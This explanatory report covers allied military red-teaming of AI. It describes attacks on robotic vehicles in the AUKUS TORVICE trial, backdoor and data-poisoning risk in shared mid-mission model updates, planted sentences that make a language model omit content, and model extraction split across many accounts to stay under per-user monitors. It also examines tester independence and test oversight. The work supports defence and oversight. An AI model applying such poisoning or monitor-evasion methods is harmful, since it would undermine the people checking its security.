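The joint trial in South Australia was part of AUKUS, the defense partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. Called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), it ran from September 4 to October 5, 2023, at the Cultana Training Area, according to Savage (2024) in the defense publication Janes. Britain brought two six-wheeled Viking robots. The United States brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with self-driving software that the US Army had developed.

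The vehicles stood in for missile launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles, but carried no weapons. While they carried out missions such as scouting a route, Australian scientists attacked them in three ways, according to Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024):

- electronic warfare, which can disrupt radio links
- lasers, aimed at the vehicles' optical sensors
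- interference with position, navigation and timing signals, such as GPS

Kimberly Sablon, an American official, spoke of "rigorous red teaming" of the partners' AI, although she may have meant an earlier AUKUS trial in Britain. TORVICE fits the description in one important way, because people outside the development teams tried to make real vehicles fail during realistic missions.

The results aren't public. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" and says the outcomes will make the systems more resilient, but it doesn't give the share of missions the vehicles completed, with or without interference. The Australian announcement calls the trial a successful demonstration, which could mean that the vehicles resisted the attacks or that the scientists learned a lot from watching them fail.

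It is also unclear how much of the trial tested the AI. A vehicle running ordinary software could also get lost when it loses GPS. An attack more specific to AI would leave every sensor working and trick the model, for example with a shadow painted on the road that it mistakes for a ditch. The public accounts don't describe an attack like this or mention poisoned data or a stolen model.

Testing two countries' vehicles could have helped the scientists locate the cause of a failure by comparing results, which a single country testing one vehicle couldn't do. If the same laser stopped both the Viking and the Jeep, they might suspect a weakness in the type of sensor. If it stopped only the Jeep, the cause could be the American software, though the two vehicles also differ in their hardware. Swapping the sensors and repeating the attack would help settle the question.

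### Joint work that stops short of an attack

In the earlier AUKUS trial, in April 2023, the partners built joint machine-learning models, changed them during flight to recognize new targets and shared them with each other, according to Janes. This raised a different security problem, because a mid-mission update leaves almost no time to look for a backdoor. If one country's data were poisoned, the altered model could reach the other two within the same mission. A red team could test this by planting a harmless trigger in one partner's data and seeing whether anyone stopped the update.

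Official accounts of later AUKUS trials are mostly about getting systems to work together. In July 2025 the partners used jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to find submarines from the sounds that floating sensors picked up. They also used autonomous vehicles against a simulated amphibious landing. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes these missions, and a British trial in March 2026, without mentioning attacks on the AI. The submarine algorithms would be worth testing against such attacks, since an enemy could try to disguise a submarine's noise.

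AUKUS planned to develop a shared "test and reference environment" in 2026 for simulating real operations, according to Ocean News' *AUKUS Nations to Build on Uncrewed and Autonomous Technology Successes from 2025*. If the environment includes simulated attacks, each country could run the same attacks on its own systems. But the United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) reports a common criticism that AUKUS's technology program is too broad to produce quick results.

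The five-nation experiment took place at Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast. It was part of the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defense research. More than 150 scientists took part, and one of the five streams was on adversarial AI, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). The director of experimentation, Chris Shanahan, said the aim was to put AI "under stress" in realistic missions. The experiment may well have included attacks on working prototypes, but the account doesn't identify a model that the scientists attacked or give results.

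The same five countries cooperate on intelligence as the Five Eyes, and their security agencies also publish joint advice, some of it co-written by the NSA's AI center. The drone's developers can follow such guidance by recording where their photographs came from, but the guidance can't show whether an intruder could still alter them.

NATO's review board for data and AI is also an adviser, which NATO (2022) set up as a forum to govern responsible use. In February 2023 the board began work on an AI certification standard due by the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023), but Britain's rulebook still described the standard as under development in November 2024. NATO's science organization and its cyber defense center in Estonia bring national experts together, but neither appears to have published an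 attack on an AI system that allied troops use.

Research for NATO can expose weaknesses that a single country might overlook. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) shows that defenses against copying a model fail when they monitor each user separately and several attackers coordinate. Suppose an allied image service raises an alarm when one account sends 1,000 suspicious queries a day. An attacker with 20 stolen accounts could send 500 from each, or 10,000 in total, without setting it off. If the accounts were split evenly among five countries and each country could see only its own users, each would see a fifth of the attack. The allies would have to combine their records to see all of it.

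| Joint effort | What the partners did | Attack on a real system? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS trial, April 2023 | Shared models and changed them in flight | Possibly | No attack results |
| TORVICE, 2023 | Attacked five robotic vehicles | Yes, mainly through signals and sensors | None |
| Technical Cooperation Program experiment | Ran five streams of AI experiments | Unclear | None |
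| Five Eyes guidance | Wrote security advice | No | The advice itself |
| NATO review board | Worked on a certification standard based on NATO's existing principles | No | None; the standard was still in development in November 2024 |

### Thirty-four test agreements

The US International Test and Evaluation Program gives a rough measure of how routine this work has become. It lets the United States and its partners test equipment together, use each other's ranges and exchange data. DOT&E, which runs the program, describes 34 agreements in effect during fiscal 2025. Sorted by main subject, they look like this:

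| Main subject | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense | 8 |
| Electronic warfare | 5 |
| Test methods for robotic vehicles | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 1 |
| Laser damage to cameras and optics | 1 |
| Other weapons, aircraft, vehicles and equipment | 16 |

None of the 34 descriptions mentions adversarial testing of AI, though one agreement is about cleaning firefighting foam out of airport trucks.

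The three robotics agreements come closest. Under the first, the US Army lends Germany instruments and software so that both countries can test autonomous vehicles in a standard way. The second sets up a working group with Germany on the same subject. The third is a working group with Italy that exchanges procedures for testing how uncrewed vehicles move and how armed ones perform. Common methods would make the results of an attack easier to compare, because both countries would already measure a vehicle's normal performance the same way.

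The laser agreement lets Britain learn how lasers damage its cameras, which helps protect the drone's sensor but not its AI model. The cybersecurity agreement is a working group of the Five Eyes countries that runs until December 2027. It is meant to make coalition missions and shared weapons more secure, so it could take on AI without a new treaty.

The list is incomplete. TORVICE and the Jervis Bay experiment took place under other arrangements, and a one-paragraph description might omit an AI test within a broader agreement. The absence of attacks on AI from all 34 descriptions is therefore weak evidence that allies never carry out such attacks together, but better evidence that they have no standard arrangement for them like the one they have for chemical suits.

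### Why allies hold back

*Classification* can make a model hard to share. Under the British rules, a model must be classified at least as highly as its training data, and combining the data may raise the classification further. If 1,000 of the drone's million photographs came from a secret source, the whole model would be secret. The developers could train a second version without those photographs for an allied red team, but they would then have to check whether attacks on it also worked on the original.

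*Export rules* can limit an ally's ability to fix a weakness that an attack reveals. The British ministry tells its teams to check whether foreign controls on data, algorithms or models would prevent them from maintaining or modifying an AI system. Suppose Britain bought the American drone and found a pattern that defeated it. If the export license didn't allow Britain to retrain the model, Britain would have to add a second sensor or wait for the American developer to retrain it.

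Ownership causes similar trouble within a single country, and an alliance adds more owners. One company may own the base model, another the training photographs and a government the flight data. Under the British rules, the contract should settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests. The tests are easy to forget, but an ally needs the attack files to check whether its own version has the same weakness. The April 2023 trial shows that governments can share models when they plan for it from the start.

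The partners may also have different standards. Before British forces use another country's AI, a senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. An American test report would help, but the United States may share only a summary. The officer would then have to accept the summary or pay for another test.

The hardest problem may be that allies are reluctant to reveal a weakness. If five countries flew the same drone and one found a pattern that hid tanks from the drone, every country it told could leak the secret. Suppose each country that knows the pattern has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, and the enemy has a 30% chance of discovering it without help. If these chances are independent, telling the other four countries raises the enemy's chance of learning the pattern that year from about 31% to 37%, but four more armies would know not to rely on the drone alone. Sharing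 looks worthwhile with these invented figures, but it might not be if the enemy were unlikely to find the pattern and nobody had a remedy.

The country that found the pattern could also keep it secret and share only the remedy, such as confirming every empty road with a thermal camera. This would protect its allies' troops sooner, but the allies couldn't test whether the remedy worked on their own drones.

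The F-35 fighter shows that allies can share sensitive results about a common weapon. Australia, Britain and the United States jointly assess the aircraft's survivability and vulnerability under an agreement that provides for test reports and runs until October 2033. The three countries could write a similar agreement for a shared AI model, but it would have to cover each new version, because an attack that failed on one version might work on the next.

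## How independent are the testers?

Even a skilled red team can produce misleading evidence if the people who want to field a weapon control the test. Suppose an Army drone has one serious weakness, and any competent team has a 60% chance of finding it. If the program manager hires one team and publishes its report, the weakness stays hidden 40% of the time. If the manager hires three teams that work separately and report honestly, but publishes only the most favorable report, the weakness stays hidden unless all three teams find it. The chance that it stays hidden is then $1-0.6^3$, or about 78%.

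Five questions help to locate this kind of control:

1. Who chooses the team?
2. Who pays for its work?
3. Who decides what it may not attack?
4. Who sees its report?
5. Does the tester gain if the military fields the system?

The table gives the usual answers for six kinds of tester, though a particular contract can change them.

| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who sets the limits | Who sees the report | Gain from fielding |
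|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service red team | Program office or test organization | The program for the test, the service for the team | Network owners, through the rules of engagement | The program and the network's owner; DOT&E if it oversees the system | None for the team, but its service may want the weapon |
| NSA | Program or command that asks for its team | The program for the test, the NSA for the team | Network owners, through the rules of engagement | The program and the network's owner; often secret | No direct gain |
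| CDAO | Itself, for models it offers to users | Its own budget | The CDAO and the vendor | The CDAO and the under secretary above it | Yes, because the Pentagon measures its speed |
| FFRDC | Program office, within the sponsor's rules | The program or the sponsor | The system's owner | The program and the sponsor | No sales, but the sponsor decides on renewal |
| Security firm | Program office or vendor | Whoever hires it | The contract | Whoever hires it | Perhaps, through repeat work or sales of a filter |
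| AI developer | Itself | Itself | Itself | Itself and anyone it chooses to tell | Yes, directly |

None of the six testers is fully independent. The AI developer is the least independent, although it has the fullest access to the model. The fourth question may matter most, because an outsider who receives the report can also learn from it who chose the team and what the team wasn't allowed to attack.

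### Conflict-of-interest rules

In the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook, section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires these centers (FFRDCs) to work in the public interest with objectivity and independence. They must also be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which come from an institution's business relationships, and fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency.

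Pentagon contracting officers have used a rewritten version of the rules for federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) since February 1, 2026, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The centers' main duties are the same, but one is stricter. The old text says the government doesn't intend FFRDCs to use their privileged access to compete with companies, while the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, forbids it. The Pentagon also won't fund a center if one of its board members sits on the board of a defense contractor, unless it has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy.

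These rules make an FFRDC more independent of companies than of the Pentagon. Because a laboratory can't sell a rival drone, it has little reason to fail a good one. But the Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors MITRE's security center, the SEI and Lincoln Laboratory. Each agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor must assess the laboratory's objectivity and independence before extending it. A laboratory that reports an embarrassing flaw in one of the office's projects is therefore criticizing the office that decides whether to extend its agreement.

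The commercial side has gaps too. The ban on competing doesn't cover an FFRDC's parent organization, so Carnegie Mellon could develop a vehicle recognizer while its institute, the SEI, tested one. Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI are also allowed to respond to solicitations for research programs, and a company that bids against them might hesitate to show them its model.

The terms for UARCs, such as APL, are looser. The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) allows a UARC to compete for science and technology work unless its main sponsor's contract forbids it. A UARC generally can't bid against companies for development or production work that uses expertise it gained from noncompetitive defense contracts. The department's *Engagement Guide* (2013) adds that UARCs may work for industry if they screen and document each job. The department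 may have changed some of these details since then.

APL may have advised the drone's maker before the Army asked it to attack the drone. The Army should ask for the screening record, because specialists who helped design a recognizer may overlook the same flaws when they test it.

For companies, a January proposal in the Federal Register (2025) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A firm has *unequal access to information* if it studies a competitor's model during a test and then bids against that competitor. It has *impaired objectivity* if it tests a filter that it sells. It creates *biased ground rules* if it writes the standard that its own product must meet. The three categories already exist in case law, but according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the overhaul of the purchasing rules left these definitions out, and the council in charge planned to issue a policy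 later.

### Two offices with two jobs

The NSA evaluates every certified cyber red team, including its own. US Cyber Command makes the final decision, but the same officer has traditionally led both organizations, and the scoring is classified. The NSA is well qualified for this job because its own staff break into networks. Still, evaluators from the Army and Navy teams could grade the NSA's team instead. The NSA would also be grading itself if it began to certify AI red teams while its security center ran one.

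The CDAO has a more direct conflict because it both promotes AI and tests it. It has to measure deployment speeds for the department's priority AI projects, and those figures go to the under secretary for research and engineering every month, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The CDAO also supplies test software, and DOT&E's *Publications* lists a document on AI that the CDAO and DOT&E produced with others.

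Someone outside the CDAO should also receive its testers' results. Suppose a tester finds, two days before a release, that planted sentences can make a language model leave bridges out of its summaries. Delaying the release would show up in the next monthly report, but the flaw might never show up anywhere. There is no public evidence that the CDAO has hidden such a finding, and its testers do get early access to the models and the people who can fix them.

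The CDAO, DARPA and the center that manages the Pentagon's test resources all answer to the same under secretary, Emil Michael, DefenseScoop reported. His office also writes guidance for developmental testers. DOT&E is the main exception, because it reports to the Secretary and to Congress.

### The cuts at DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. In its June 2026 review, GAO counted these authorized civilian positions:

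| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure from the same review, 126 positions, of which 106 were filled. The 37 positions missing from the table may have belonged to two directorates that DOT&E abolished. The initial cut was between 66% and 76%, depending on which starting figure is used. The Cyber Assessment Program has since recovered nearly all its positions, but the land warfare staff, who presumably handle most Army programs, have not.

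The list of systems under DOT&E's oversight also shrank, but news and official accounts disagree about when it held 173 systems. Breaking Defense wrote that it held 173 in May 2025 and that DOT&E then removed 90, which would have left about 83. GAO's figures show that 173 remained after the removals, down from 265 the year before. This fits the date DOT&E gives for the 173 count, September 30, 2025.

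The staff cuts didn't necessarily cause all of this reduction. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programs had finished testing or ended, and that DOT&E decided others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, each person has more systems to oversee. GAO's table shows 62 positions in the four warfare areas before the cuts, or one for every 4.3 systems. In January 2026 there were 28, or one for every 6.2 systems if the shorter list hadn't changed in length by then.

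The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. DOT&E's senior deputies, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, lost their posts. Their more junior replacements may find it harder to tell an admiral that a test was inadequate.

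The same staff warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. They had watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they weren't neutral, and GAO didn't confirm any such case. But the lost positions and the interruption in data are easier to verify than a general complaint about workload.

Hegseth argued in the order that DOT&E did redundant work that no law required, which slowed the delivery of good weapons. The order estimated that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) notes that the services also have their own test teams, though those teams belong to the services that want the weapons. In November 2025 Hegseth gave a broader justification: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delay does have a real downside, since soldiers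 who wait three years for a thoroughly tested drone must fight without it in the meantime.

The Pentagon's case would be more convincing if it had published the internal review behind the order. In an August letter, members of the armed services committees asked for that analysis and objected to the removal of DOT&E's annual reports from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The law they quote requires an unclassified version for Congress, which differs from posting one publicly, so the Pentagon may have met the letter of that requirement while leaving the public less information to check.

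DOT&E hasn't obviously become more lenient. In fiscal 2025 it judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It judged 3 of 13 suitable for use in the field, or 23%, compared with 48%. But these rates may not show the effect of the cuts, because almost two-thirds of the fiscal year had passed before they were made, and an understaffed office is more likely to overlook a bad system than to give it a good rating.

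### The Barrier Removal Board

The strategy that set the 30-day target for new models also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, including testing requirements. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* apparently describes the same body and places it in the research and engineering office.

Federal law sets out DOT&E's main duties, so the board can't abolish operational testing of major weapons. Much of the adversarial testing of AI has less protection. A department manual requires testing AI against data poisoning and evasion, and a department instruction requires cyber red teams to be certified. The board could apparently waive either requirement. If the Army's drone stayed off DOT&E's list, rules like these might be almost the only ones requiring anyone to attack its model.

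Some waivers will be sensible, because old rules can fit new software badly. The more serious objection is that the strategy doesn't mention any compensating controls to replace a waived rule, as Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026). For the drone, the waiver might expire after six months and forbid strikes based only on the drone's labels until the Army has run the missing test. The law article *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticizes the board for turning oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The board's waivers don't appear to be public, so it's difficult to tell how often it has waived testing rules.

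### Systems that testers may not attack

A network's owner can weaken a test without any waiver by closing part of the system to the attackers. DOT&E reported such closures in fiscal 2025 but didn't name or count the networks and subsystems involved. It judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. Its reasons for the low ratings also included poor simulations and too little data.

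Owners sometimes have good reasons for these limits. A red team that crashed the controls of a working satellite could cut off troops who depended on it. But an owner could also put the part of a system that would do worst in testing off limits. If the Army barred testers from the drone's update server, the red team could truthfully report that it had found no way to replace the model file, but the report would be nearly worthless.

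The testers could reduce this problem by assuming that an enemy already controls the closed server. They would give the red team that enemy's access on a copy of the drone's network and see what the team could do next. This wouldn't show how hard the real server is to break into, so the report should also name the server, the official who closed it and the reason.

DOT&E has some power to insist on this for systems on its list, because it approves their test plans. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 plans, often with conditions, and rejected one. For systems off the list, the red team may have to negotiate with the program office, which wants a good result.

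### When attackers help with the repairs

A team that keeps its distance from the developers can waste much of its time rediscovering flaws the developers already know about. *Purple teaming* avoids this by having attackers (red) and defenders (blue) share findings and fix faults immediately. The attackers might replace the drone's model file in the morning and show the administrators how they did it. The administrators could add a signature check after lunch, and the attackers could try again that afternoon. The same repair could take weeks if it went through a formal report. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program runs sessions like this.

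But purple teaming is weak evidence that the drone is secure. The administrators knew an attack was coming, so nobody learned whether they would have noticed it without warning. The attackers helped design the repair, so they may be inclined to think it works. Even if the session closed every known hole, it could have missed many others.

DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, partly because flaws are cheaper to fix early. The savings could be large, but a contractor chooses the conditions of its own tests. An independent evaluator should therefore see all the raw results, including the failures, and be able to order more tests.

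The Army could use purple teaming while the drone is still changing, then bring in a second team that had no part in the repairs and reports to someone outside the program. If the Army also kept an unrepaired copy of the system, the second team could help to estimate how many weaknesses both teams had missed. Suppose the purple team found $a=12$ weaknesses. The second team attacks the unrepaired copy without seeing that list and finds $b=10$, of which $c=6$ are also on the purple team's list. It has found half of the purple team's weaknesses, so its 10 are probably about half of the total:

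$$N\approx\frac{ab}{c}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together the teams found 16 different weaknesses, which suggests that about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The findings of two teams with the same training and tools would probably overlap even more, so the Army should choose the second team from another service or a laboratory.
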